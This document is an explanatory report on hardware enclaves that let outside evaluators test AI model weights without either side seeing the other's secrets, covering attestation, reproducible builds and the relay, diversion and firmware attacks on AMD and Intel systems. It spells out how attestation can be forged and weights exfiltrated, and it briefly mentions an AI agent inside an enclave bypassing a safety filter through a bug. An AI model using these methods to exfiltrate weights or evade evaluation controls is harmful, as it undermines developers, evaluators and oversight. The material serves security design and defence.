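# Trust assumptions in hardware enclaves that give outsiders access to AI model weights

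## What a hardware enclave is and who has to be trusted

Developers of advanced AI models often let outside organisations test those models for dangerous capabilities, such as useful help with a biological weapon, before release. These evaluators mostly send text to the model and read its replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. It does not let evaluators see the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, or the intermediate values it computes. A hardware enclave, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and system software, can allow deeper access. The evaluator's tests can run on the developer's weights inside the enclave without either side seeing what the other supplied.

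Black-box tests miss information that deeper access would provide. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that limited access makes evaluations less rigorous and lowers confidence in them. Evaluators also tend to get days rather than weeks for testing, and they often cannot verify what they are told about the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists methods that need more than an interface, including mechanistic interpretability (studying the computations inside the network), gradient analysis (measuring how the output shifts when inputs or weights change slightly) and fine-tuning (training the model a little further to see which abilities appear). All of these require the evaluator's code to have access to the weights. Developers resist handing over the weights because anyone with a copy can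 run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copy. Testing on the developer's premises would avoid a transfer, and the 2025 paper describes this format as preferable but unfeasible for now.

Evaluators also need to protect their test questions. If the questions reach the developer, they can end up in later training, and a good score then means little. A government may also prefer not to send a company questions about biological weapons at all. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the dilemma from the perspective of Google, which develops the Gemini models: either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the developer hands over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure access protect only the model owner's secrets. One of these proposals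 requires the owner to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

A double-blind evaluation hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the test prompts from the developer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in. A 2026 pilot tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Keeping both secrets depends on the chip's maker, whoever wrote its firmware, whoever checks the enclave's credentials, and the data centre's operator, which is sometimes the model's developer.

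### How an enclave keeps secrets from its own host

A computer runs its software in layers. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) lists them roughly in the order they start: code fixed in the processor, firmware that sets up memory and devices, a bootloader, and the operating system's kernel. A cloud server also has a hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. In a standard set-up, the cloud operator controls the hypervisor, which can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. Encrypting the weights on disk and on the network does not protect them from the operator while the model runs, because the processor has to work on the unencrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes methods for computing directly on encrypted data as too immature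 for AI models at the scale and speed required.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines an enclave (or "trusted execution environment") in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, change that data, or change the code that runs there. The potentially unauthorised parties include the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators, as well as the service provider and the owner of the infrastructure. The protection has to start in the chip's hardware because an attacker who controls a lower layer may be able to bypass any defence in the layers above.

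Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protect part of a single application, and programmers had to write software specially for them. Newer designs, chiefly AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. These confidential virtual machines suit AI work because ordinary software runs in them with little change. But they add an operating system to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the enclave's guarantees.

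Memory encryption provides much of an enclave's protection. In AMD's design, each virtual machine has its own encryption key, which the hardware generates at random and keeps in registers that software cannot read directly. Data is unencrypted inside the processor. A circuit encrypts it on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, as Intel (2026) explains for its own chips. On an AMD machine, a hypervisor that reads the enclave's memory gets ciphertext. On an Intel machine with TDX, it gets a fixed, meaningless pattern, because the memory system marks which data belongs to an enclave and does not return even the ciphertext to anyone else.

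Both vendors acknowledge, though, that encryption alone is not enough. Suppose a program stores a counter in memory, and the hypervisor copies the encrypted value, waits for the program to update the counter, and then puts the old copy back. The old copy still decrypts correctly, so the program continues with an outdated number. This is called a replay attack, and it violates a property called freshness. According to AMD (2020), SEV-SNP is meant to ensure that when a virtual machine reads a page of its private memory, it either gets the value it last wrote or receives an error. To enforce this, the processor keeps a table that records the owner of each four-kilobyte page of memory available to virtual machines, and it blocks anyone else from writing to that page. The table defends against software on the host, but not against a device wired between the processor and the memory.

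This isolation is of little use to a remote developer who cannot tell whether it is switched on. Three further mechanisms address this problem. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the software loaded into the enclave, and changing even one byte of that software changes the hash. Attestation is a report of the measurement and the state of the hardware, signed by the chip with a private attestation key that the vendor certifies through a chain of certificates. Key release means handing over a decryption key only after the report has passed inspection. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that a protected virtual machine without attestation does not count as confidential computing, because nothing then withholds secrets from a machine with the wrong settings.

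### One evaluation, step by step

The mechanisms are easier to judge in a concrete case. A developer wants an outside evaluator to test a model on rented servers in a commercial cloud. The steps below follow the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with the evaluator in the place of the customer who supplies confidential inputs. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now goes by the name Irregular.)

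Before anything runs, the parties agree on the program that will run inside the enclave. It fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them, loads the model, feeds it the tests and sends out the results. Because the program handles both sides' secrets unencrypted, its author could defeat all later safeguards with a few lines that copy the weights or the tests to the outside. Both sides therefore need to read the source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. The reference design recommends a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code independently and checks that the compiled programs are identical. If only one party builds the program, the other has no assurance that it matches the source. An attacker could also compromise the program through outside libraries or the compiler.

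The developer then encrypts the weights, uploads them to cloud storage and keeps the key in a key management system, a server that stores keys and releases them under set rules. At this stage the cloud operator holds only ciphertext, which it can delete or copy. A thief who takes a copy may keep it in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher years later.

Next the cloud operator starts the confidential virtual machine, using its own software to load the firmware, bootloader and kernel. Reshetova and Bilbao point out in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that none of these should be trusted until attestation has confirmed them. The processor and its security firmware compute the measurement, which gives the chip vendor and the author of the security firmware the decisive power at this step. A hidden defect in the processor could expose the enclave's memory, and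 malicious security firmware could record the measurement of the approved program while a different one runs.

To prove what it is, the enclave generates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key, and puts the public key in an attestation report that the chip signs. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement in the report with the one the parties agreed on. Developers can write their own verifier, but many rely on an attestation service from a chip vendor or cloud operator. A corrupt service could approve a fake enclave. A thief with a stolen attestation key could also get one approved, because the forged report would carry a genuine signature and an honest verifier would accept it.

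Once the report passes, the key management system encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave. The operator's software relays the message but cannot decrypt it. The cloud's built-in key management service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it gives the cloud operator a way to get the key. Anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there could also grant themselves decryption rights by editing a policy. Developers can remove both risks by running the system on their own machines, but it is hard to build the system securely and check attestation reports correctly. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, finds that mature software for tying attestation to the delivery of secrets is still lacking.

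The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processors that do the heavy computation. These processors need their own protections. From this point, the unencrypted weights are on a machine that belongs to someone else. Before sending any tests, the evaluator should run a separate attestation check and encrypt the tests so that only the enclave can read them. An evaluator who skips this check has to trust what the developer says the program does with the tests.

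Attestation gives less protection while the tests run than it does at the start. A measurement mostly describes the software at launch, so it doesn't show whether an attacker exploited a bug afterwards, as the Confidential Computing Consortium notes. In many deployments, the measurement covers only the virtual machine's base image, not the applications that run on it. Ordinary virtual machines also usually include remote login services, which let an administrator make changes after the measurement. A strict design removes these services and measures the application too.

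The developer can also cheat simply by supplying the wrong model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a system of this kind can certify that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. This does not establish that the weights supplied are the ones customers will later use. The parties can record a fingerprint of the weights, but someone still has to compare it with the model in service.

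Finally, the program determines the form in which results leave the enclave. A list of scores reveals little about the weights. But an evaluator allowed to run its own interpretability code and export arbitrary files could copy parts of the weights into the output, so the developer will want to limit the output's format and size. The evaluator will want the enclave to sign the results so that neither side can edit them afterwards.

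### Who could do what

The table shows what each party could do if it were dishonest or controlled by an attacker while the others behaved properly. It assumes the developer runs its own key management system. "Firmware author" means whoever writes the security firmware inside the trusted computing base, often the chip vendor.

| Party | Read the weights | Read the tests | Falsify results | Stop the service |
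|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Yes, through a planted flaw or a false attestation key | Yes, by the same routes | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing certificates |
| Firmware author | Yes, by weakening isolation or misreporting measurements | Yes, by the same routes | Yes | Yes, with a faulty update |
| Attestation service | Yes, by approving a fake enclave | Yes, if the evaluator relies on the same service | Yes, by approving a fake enclave | Yes, by rejecting valid reports |
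| Cloud operator | Not through normal administration; possibly through physical or side-channel attacks | Same as for the weights | Not through normal administration | Yes, at any time |
| Author of the enclave software | Yes, unless reviewers catch the leak | Yes, unless reviewers catch it | Yes, unless reviewers catch it | Yes |
| Developer | Already holds them | Only through unreviewed software | Yes, by supplying a different model | Yes, by withholding the key |
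| Evaluator | Only through a software bug or loose output rules | Already holds them | Yes, by misreporting unsigned results | Yes, by withholding the tests |

Some of these powers can only be exploited with someone else's help. The attestation service, for example, never touches the weights, so a false approval from it helps only someone who can also obtain the encrypted file and pose as the enclave. The cloud operator is well placed to do both. NVIDIA similarly warns in its deployment guidance that confidential computing does not protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, or against a malicious software image from the model's provider.

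The enclave makes the difference in the cloud operator's row, which would read "yes" in every column for an ordinary rented server. This improvement matters most when one company fills two roles. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer under test and the cloud operator, so the evaluators depended on the enclave to keep their questions hidden from Google.

### Three guarantees, of which enclaves offer two

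Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that nobody reads what they should not, which here covers the weights and the tests. Integrity means that nobody tampers with the computation or its data, so the scores are what the agreed program produced. Availability means that the service runs when its users need it. Enclaves are designed to provide the first two but not availability. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory, and AMD guarantees that it can end a virtual machine at any time, without the machine being able to prevent it. This stops a hostile tenant from seizing the server. In the running example, the operator can switch off the machine halfway through a test, and the developer can refuse to release the key for a second run if the first had embarrassing results. Neither act exposes the weights or changes a score.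 An evaluator who needs a guarantee that the test will take place has to get it from a contract or a regulator.

AMD officially trusts the processor, its security firmware and the protected virtual machine, and assumes that everything else on the host is malicious, including the BIOS (the start-up firmware), the hypervisor and attached devices. Its threat model excludes denial of service against the virtual machine, many side channels (unintended signals, such as timing, that reveal protected data) and tampering with the memory bus while the machine runs. Intel likewise leaves much of the defence against side channels to the software inside the enclave (*TDXRay*, 2026) and excludes from its threat model attacks that use a device between processor and memory (*TEE.fail*, 2025).

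Industry documents do not fully agree on that last exclusion. The Confidential Computing Consortium counted "bus and cache monitoring" among the basic physical attacks that enclaves should address and put only long-term or invasive ones out of scope, though it acknowledged that vendors differ on borderline cases. In 2025, researchers read enclave data from the memory bus of current servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand. The objection is strong for a developer who places weights in someone else's data centre, because the operator the enclave is meant to shut out also has physical access to the servers.

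## Attestation: how a remote party checks the machine, and who vouches for it

The developer in the running example never sees the server it rents. Its key management system has to decide whether to release the key to the weights based on a signed report, sent over the network from a machine someone else controls. The system has to check the signature, the measurement and a nonce, which is a random number it chose for this one request, as Bicakci explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A report that passes is good evidence that the approved software started in a genuine enclave, provided the vendor has kept its keys safe and the enclave design is sound.

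### From a secret in the chip to a released key

The chain begins in the factory, where the vendor puts a different secret into each chip. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025) describes how the security firmware on AMD processors derives the attestation key from this secret and the version numbers of the current firmware. A firmware update therefore changes the key, so someone who steals the key of an outdated version cannot use it to sign a report for the patched version unless they also obtained the secret it was derived from. AMD certifies the attestation key with an intermediate key, and the intermediate key with a root key whose private half it keeps to itself.

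AMD offers cloud providers another kind of attestation key, derived from a seed that AMD's key distribution service holds for each enrolled provider. This key lets the provider move virtual machines between servers. Its signature identifies the provider instead of a particular chip, and its security depends on how well AMD guards the seed.

Intel's route has more steps. The TDX module, which manages enclaves on the processor, produces a report that only the same machine can check. A helper program called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with an attestation key, producing what Intel calls a quote. Another helper enclave signs the attestation key with a provisioning key, which Intel certifies. The quoting enclave runs on SGX, Intel's older technology, so a flaw in SGX can undermine reports about TDX machines.

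NVIDIA publishes little about its attestation scheme. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100 graphics processor (GPU) from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key certifies the attestation key. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine then checks a chain of five certificates. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.

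| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the attestation key | Created for Intel's quoting enclave | Chip secret plus firmware version, or a seed AMD holds for a cloud provider | Fused secret plus firmware measurements |
| Who certifies it | Intel, through the machine's provisioning key | AMD, through an intermediate key | NVIDIA, through the chip's identity key |
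| What the report measures | The virtual machine at launch, plus four run-time registers | The virtual machine at launch | GPU firmware and configuration, in 64 records |
| Vendor service behind the check | Intel's certificate authority | AMD's key distribution service | NVIDIA's revocation and reference-value services |

Besides the measurement, a processor's report contains the platform's security version and 64 bytes that the enclave can fill with any data. The security version lets the developer refuse machines with known flaws, even if their signatures are genuine. The 64 bytes usually hold the nonce. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden stresses in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (2026) that the nonce must come from the remote party. (RATS is the attestation working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which sets internet standards.) A machine that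 picks its own nonce could prepare a report in advance and present it after its state has changed.

A server with GPUs needs two checks, one of the virtual machine and one of the GPU's firmware. The developer and the evaluator have agreed on the expected measurement of the virtual machine, but NVIDIA supplies the expected values for the firmware. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the remote party checks a TDX quote together with a GPU report, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the whole chain validates. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes a "key-release authority" responsible for the expected values and rules used to release the weights' key. By default, this authority has no administrative access to the host or the virtual machine. In the running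 example, the developer is the key-release authority.

### Who runs the checks

Anyone with the right software can check a signature against Intel's or AMD's certificates. NVIDIA's verifier can also run locally, but Gu and colleagues found that it contacts NVIDIA several times during a check. One NVIDIA service reports whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and another supplies the expected firmware values. NVIDIA therefore makes the chip, certifies its key, defines which firmware is acceptable and decides when to revoke a chip's certificate, and customers have no independent source for any of these.

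On a public cloud, customers must also trust the operator. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential computing offers of the major public clouds and found that every provider keeps control of critical parts of the trusted software. Some intervene in the attestation process, and most offers require customers to rely on the provider to perform attestation, which defeats much of the purpose of confidential computing. The German health-IT body gematik, by contrast, requires confidential computing for electronic patient records so that operators technically cannot reach the data.

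Amazon's Nitro Enclaves go furthest in this direction, since Amazon's own hypervisor measures the code and protects the signing keys. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) accept this reliance on Amazon and argue that a customer who already relies on the cloud gains little from adding another trusted party. That argument fails when the cloud provider is also the developer under test, as Google was in the Gemini pilot.

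A test on GPUs may also need separate services to verify the processor and the accelerator. Sardar objects to a draft standard that divides the work this way, because a single broken verifier breaks the whole result. Each verifier also receives data that identifies the machine. A developer who runs one verifier for both components avoids relying on separate services, but must keep up with two vendors' report formats and security updates.

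### What a thief could forge with a stolen key

A signature proves only that someone had the signing key. If a thief obtained the private key that AMD, Intel or NVIDIA uses to certify chips, they could create attestation keys for processors that don't exist and sign reports for software that never ran. Every verifier that trusts the vendor's root certificate would accept them. The only general remedy would be to replace that root, which would invalidate the reports of genuine machines until they had new certificates. A thief who stole the seed that AMD holds for one provider could forge reports only for that provider's servers.

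The theft of a single chip's attestation key is more likely, and for one developer it can be just as bad. The thief can run an ordinary program on an ordinary computer, copy the agreed measurement into a report, and sign it with the stolen key. The developer's key management system then accepts the report and sends the key that decrypts the weights to a machine with no isolation. In Sardar's account of such an attack, the attestation key can come from any machine in the world, not just the server the developer rented, so a verifier that accepts every genuine chip depends on the worst-guarded one. Researchers have extracted working keys with devices wired into a server's memory bus, and other researchers have used flaws in start-up code to forge reports without stealing a key.

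Vendors can revoke a stolen key, but only once they know about the theft. A verifier could accept only certain chips, because an AMD report signed with a chip's own key can include that chip's identifier. The verifier would need a trustworthy list of identifiers, and participants in the IETF's discussions have asked where such a list would come from. For an evaluation on a few rented servers, someone could compile the list by inspecting the machines. If the cloud operator supplies the list, the developer still has to trust the operator.

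### Where the machine is, and what happens after launch

Even an accurate report from an intact chip does not identify the building the machine is in or who owns it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not address where a machine physically is. AMD's provider keys are a partial exception, since they identify the cloud company, though not the data centre. A developer who agreed on servers in a guarded facility could therefore receive a valid report from the same type of chip in an attacker's workshop. The workshop machine would be running the agreed software, but the attacker would have as much time as they liked with the hardware.

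Products also differ in how much software the launch measurement covers. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that AMD's measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so somebody could keep the approved firmware and change the operating system above it. Measured direct boot closes this gap. The hypervisor writes hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up options into a table inside the firmware image, and the firmware checks each part against the table. The processor measures the table too, so a different kernel produces a different measurement.

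Intel TDX has one register for the launch measurement and four that software can extend later. The first three of those four usually record firmware settings, the kernel and the start-up options, and the fourth is free for events after start-up. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value and the new entry, so later software cannot erase what earlier software recorded. But the registers cover only what software records, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running system leaves no entry unless a monitor detects the attack and logs it.

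Clouds also use virtual TPMs, which are software versions of the security chip that records each step of a computer's startup. They are generally weaker than the physical chip because the hypervisor helps manage them and their state is often stored on the host in an encrypted file, which the host can replace with an older copy.

In an AI evaluation, the most important components, the weights and the tests, are loaded after launch. Jin and colleagues built a system with the same structure. An Amazon enclave loaded and measured an open-source program containing a safety filter, and that program then loaded a private AI agent, which the enclave did not measure. For each answer, the program put a hash of the question and the response into a new report. The researchers altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change.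 Creating a report took about a tenth of a second. An evaluation program could use the same method to put hashes of the weights, the tests and the scores in one signed record.

These trials tested tampering from outside, not attacks by an agent within the measured program. The researchers warn that a bug letting the agent run commands inside the enclave would let it bypass the filter. The attestation report would still be valid after such an attack. They advise loading only material that cannot execute, such as prompts. A plain file of weights can meet that condition, but an evaluator's own interpretability code cannot, so the deeper forms of access need protection that attestation does not provide.

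### Tracing a measurement back to source code

A measurement means little unless someone can compile the source code and obtain the same hash, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build. Ordinary compilation often changes the hash even though the program behaves the same. A compiler may insert the date or the name of its working folder, process files in a different order on another disk, or use a newer version of an outside library. A reproducible build has to remove every such variation.

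Few enclave projects let outsiders reproduce the enclave's measurement from source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 enclave deployments in *They don't care about this*, drawn from a public list of open-source projects and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Of these, 88 could not be checked because they did not provide both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27 but could reproduce the measurement of only ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. About 91 per cent of the deployments therefore failed the check.

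The obstacles to reproducing a build were often mundane. Microsoft's CCF framework became reproducible once its developers disclosed the name of a build folder. Versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server for enclaves created a new certificate during every build, so no two builds had the same measurement. The older version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, included a signature made with an undisclosed key, so users could read the source but could not confirm that the production enclave ran it.

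Build tools mattered more for reproducibility than the type of chip. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used build systems designed for reproducibility succeeded, compared with about 5 per cent of those with no specified build system. Differences between Intel's and AMD's technologies were not statistically significant. In interviews with 12 SGX developers, only one described reproducibility as a priority.

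The failure rate does not carry over directly to AI evaluations. More than four-fifths of the sample used SGX, only three deployments used TDX, and most projects were trying to serve strangers who had only the public documentation. A developer and an evaluator can share an exact build environment in private, but they have to plan for it from the start, and TDX measurements can be hard to reproduce. For Secret Network's newer version, which uses TDX, Wilde and colleagues matched the launch measurement and one of the four run-time registers, but never found out why the other three differed.

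For code that is too sensitive to show to the other party, researchers propose attested builds, in which the compiler runs in an enclave. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder takes in private source code and issues a signed report with separate hashes of the source, the build settings and the finished program. An outsider can then confirm that a running program came from a particular source without seeing the source or the program. *Kettle* (2026) lets code owners check the builder too, by making the builder's image reproducible and publishing its measurement. Owners check that measurement before sending their source code in encrypted form.

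An attested build does not show whether the source code is harmless. Someone both sides trust has to read the code, or the evaluator has to accept a hash of unknown code. The build report also depends on the same kind of chip and vendor keys as the evaluation, so someone with a stolen attestation key could forge that report too. NVIDIA says the parties do not, in practice, need unrestricted review of each other's source code, but that high-assurance deployments may require source review or evidence of a reproducible build. Model weights worth stealing seem to clearly warrant this stricter approach.

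### Reports that belong to a different machine

A genuine attestation report can describe a different machine from the one the developer is connected to. Developers commonly send secrets over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) point out that they need a guarantee that the TLS connection ends inside the enclave. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) had already described relay attacks, in which a compromised endpoint presents a third system's properties as its own.

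The usual defence is to put a hash of the enclave's public TLS key into the 64 free bytes of the report. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains why this should work. If an attacker forwards a genuine report from a different endpoint, the key in the handshake does not match the hash, and the verifier refuses. An attacker who instead passes the encrypted traffic on to the enclave cannot read it. The argument assumes that the enclave's private TLS key never leaks.

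Sardar and several co-authors studied what happens when secrets leak. They used ProVerif, a program that models a protocol's messages as symbols, gives an attacker control of the network and searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a stated guarantee. One analysis, with Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura, covers diversion attacks, in which an attacker who holds an attestation key stolen from some machine redirects the developer's connection to that machine. Sardar reports in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this works against Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a draft IETF standard. A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, explained that the measurement does not include the server's name. Without an ordinary web certificate, the client has no proof of which server it has reached.

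The other analysis concerns relay attacks, in which an attacker uses the enclave's temporary TLS key, rather than an attestation key, to present a genuine enclave's report as their own. The paper, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, was accepted at ESORICS 2026, a European security conference. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. The team used ProVerif to test seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake, and showed that all seven are open to relay attacks. Four use a single value: a random number from the TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early from the handshake's keys, or the server's public key. The other three combine these. The team started from a version of the protocol in which it had already fixed diversion, although SC Media's *Confidential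 computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents the seven tests as part of the diversion problem.

Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads, was the first affected product with a public entry in the CVE catalogue of security flaws. The entry, *CVE-2026-33697*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues also list Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Meta AI system, several Privasys products and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium. Meta's system had passed an extensive review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which did not use formal analysis and missed the problem. The Consortium archived its prototype in July 2026, and Privasys changed its design in September. Sardar's team still counted Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month. A later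 entry, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), limits the flaw in Contrast to those versions.

The attack is harder than the severity score may suggest. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack to get the TLS key. Someone who can do that to the developer's own server may be able to take the weights directly. The relay attack matters because the attacker can instead run the approved software on a server in their own workshop, extract the TLS key there, and impersonate the well-guarded server that the developer meant to reach. Sardar's team also argues that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, because most known hardware attacks have lower severity scores. That comparison is weak evidence, since several of the most serious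 hardware attacks have no score.

The vulnerable IETF draft standard was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A successor draft, written for the SEAT working group, changes the value that ties the report to the connection and adds another attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues reply that the new value still contains no secret shared by both ends, and that if the later attestation solves the problem, the earlier one is needless complexity. They want attestation only after the handshake, with the report tied to a value that both sides derive from the finished connection. Sardar co-wrote that rival proposal, and its formal proof was still in progress in April 2026. His attack findings are better supported, since vendors have confirmed them and IETF participants have reproduced them.

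*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another repair, which ties the report to the server's public contribution to the shared secret. That contribution changes with each full handshake, so a thief would need the private number behind that one connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proves which organisation owns the machine, arguing that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to hardware that an attacker can physically reach. This helps a developer who fears only outsiders, but does little for one who wanted an enclave because it did not trust the data centre's staff.

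## Firmware and start-up code beneath the enclave

An attestation report depends on code that runs before the enclave exists. This code sets up the memory protections, measures the virtual machine and signs the result, so a flaw in it can lead to a false report with a genuine signature. The developer in the running example can compile the evaluation program and compare hashes, but cannot do the same for most of the code beneath that program. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks on this layer of AMD's servers. Each let a malicious host read and alter a confidential virtual machine's memory without stealing a key or connecting hardware to the memory bus.

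### Code that only the vendor can sign

AMD's trusted low-level code consists of microcode and the firmware of a security co-processor, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde explain in *FABRICKED*. Microcode is code inside the processor that carries out its more complex instructions, and AMD can patch it. The co-processor is a small Arm processor on the same chip. It starts before the main cores, creates confidential virtual machines, measures them and signs their attestation reports.

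Intel TDX relies on a module that runs on the main cores, in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter, rather than on a separate co-processor. At start-up, other Intel-signed code checks that the rest of the platform has the right settings.

Customers cannot replace any of this code, because the chips accept only versions the vendor has signed. They can inspect some of it. AMD has published the source of the co-processor's firmware for its Zen 4 generation, but a customer cannot confirm that a rented server runs firmware built from exactly that source. Microcode is harder to inspect. For the *SKYFALL* attack, researchers had to recover decrypted patches from inside the processor.

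AMD writes part of the motherboard firmware, known as the BIOS or UEFI, but declares it untrusted because the motherboard's maker supplies the rest and cloud operators often design their own boards. Schlüter and colleagues replaced one module of this firmware with their own code, and SEV-SNP still switched on normally. Some boards have a separate chip that rejects firmware without the board maker's signature. SEV-SNP does not use this check, and the check does not stop an operator who makes the board from replacing the firmware.

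The trusted parts still depend on this untrusted firmware. A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. The motherboard firmware detects which devices are installed, so it sets some of the rules for which addresses lead to memory and which lead to a device such as a graphics card. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the BIOS and hypervisor can be trusted to do this on ordinary servers. Confidential computing treats both as untrusted, but they can still reconfigure the network. A malicious BIOS or hypervisor can therefore cause the co-processor's writes to end up in the wrong place without producing an error.

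### The table that records who owns each page

To defend against replay attacks, AMD's Reverse Map Table records the owner of each memory page and the address at which the owner expects to find it. The hardware checks the table whenever a processor core or device tries to access memory.

The table sits in ordinary main memory, so some of its entries stop the hypervisor from editing the pages that hold the table itself. The co-processor writes these entries during start-up, and until then the hypervisor can write to that memory freely. An attacker who blocks or corrupts those first writes can keep access to the table after SEV-SNP has switched on.

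The most valuable target the table protects is the page of metadata that the co-processor keeps for each virtual machine. The page holds the machine's measurement and a bit that records whether its owner allows debugging. When that bit is on, the co-processor will decrypt any of the virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor. The co-processor encrypts the page, but the encryption cannot detect changes, so only the table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it.

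An attacker who gets past the table can switch on the debug bit by repeatedly altering its encrypted value, since each try has an even chance of working. They can also copy the encrypted measurement of an approved virtual machine over that of a malicious one, and AMD's genuine key will then sign a report that describes the wrong software.

Either result would be enough to steal model weights. With debugging on, the hypervisor could read the decryption key from the enclave's memory once the developer has released the key. A forged measurement would cause the developer's key management system to send the key to a program the attacker wrote. The enclave's owner is unlikely to notice the debugging change, because they see that setting only in the attestation report, and the attacker can change it after that report.

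### Attacks during start-up

*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited a gap in the table's protection while the co-processor was filling it in. Processor cores hold recently written data in caches and copy it to main memory later. A malicious hypervisor could place data in a cache in advance and let it reach the table's memory during a short window without access checks. Corrupting the entry that protects the table exposed all the others, and the attack worked every time.

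The RMPocalypse attack needed only control of the hypervisor. The researchers used the attack to switch on debugging, fake attestation, restore an old processor state and inject code. AMD reproduced the problem and attributed it to a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. The server maker MiTAC Computing reported in its *Security Center* on 13 October 2025 that AMD had released fixes.

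Fabricked (2026) exploited two flaws to keep the co-processor's writes from reaching the table. The co-processor did not check that the motherboard firmware had locked the Infinity Fabric's routing settings, and the fabric applied its rules for devices to the co-processor's traffic before its rules for memory. The researchers' modified firmware skipped the lock, and their hypervisor then routed the table's addresses to a device. SEV-SNP started without an error, and the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there.

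AMD's firmware checked that the table was in real memory and did not overlap with any device, but it relied on a map of memory that did not reflect the attacker's changes to the routing. On a Zen 5 processor, switching on debugging took about two tries and 1.6 milliseconds on average over 1,006 runs, and forging attestation worked every time. The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware.

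AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* bulletin lists fixed firmware for server chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5, the three SEV-SNP generations that the ETH team studied. AMD released the firmware between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The bulletin also gives the values that appear in a patched machine's attestation report.

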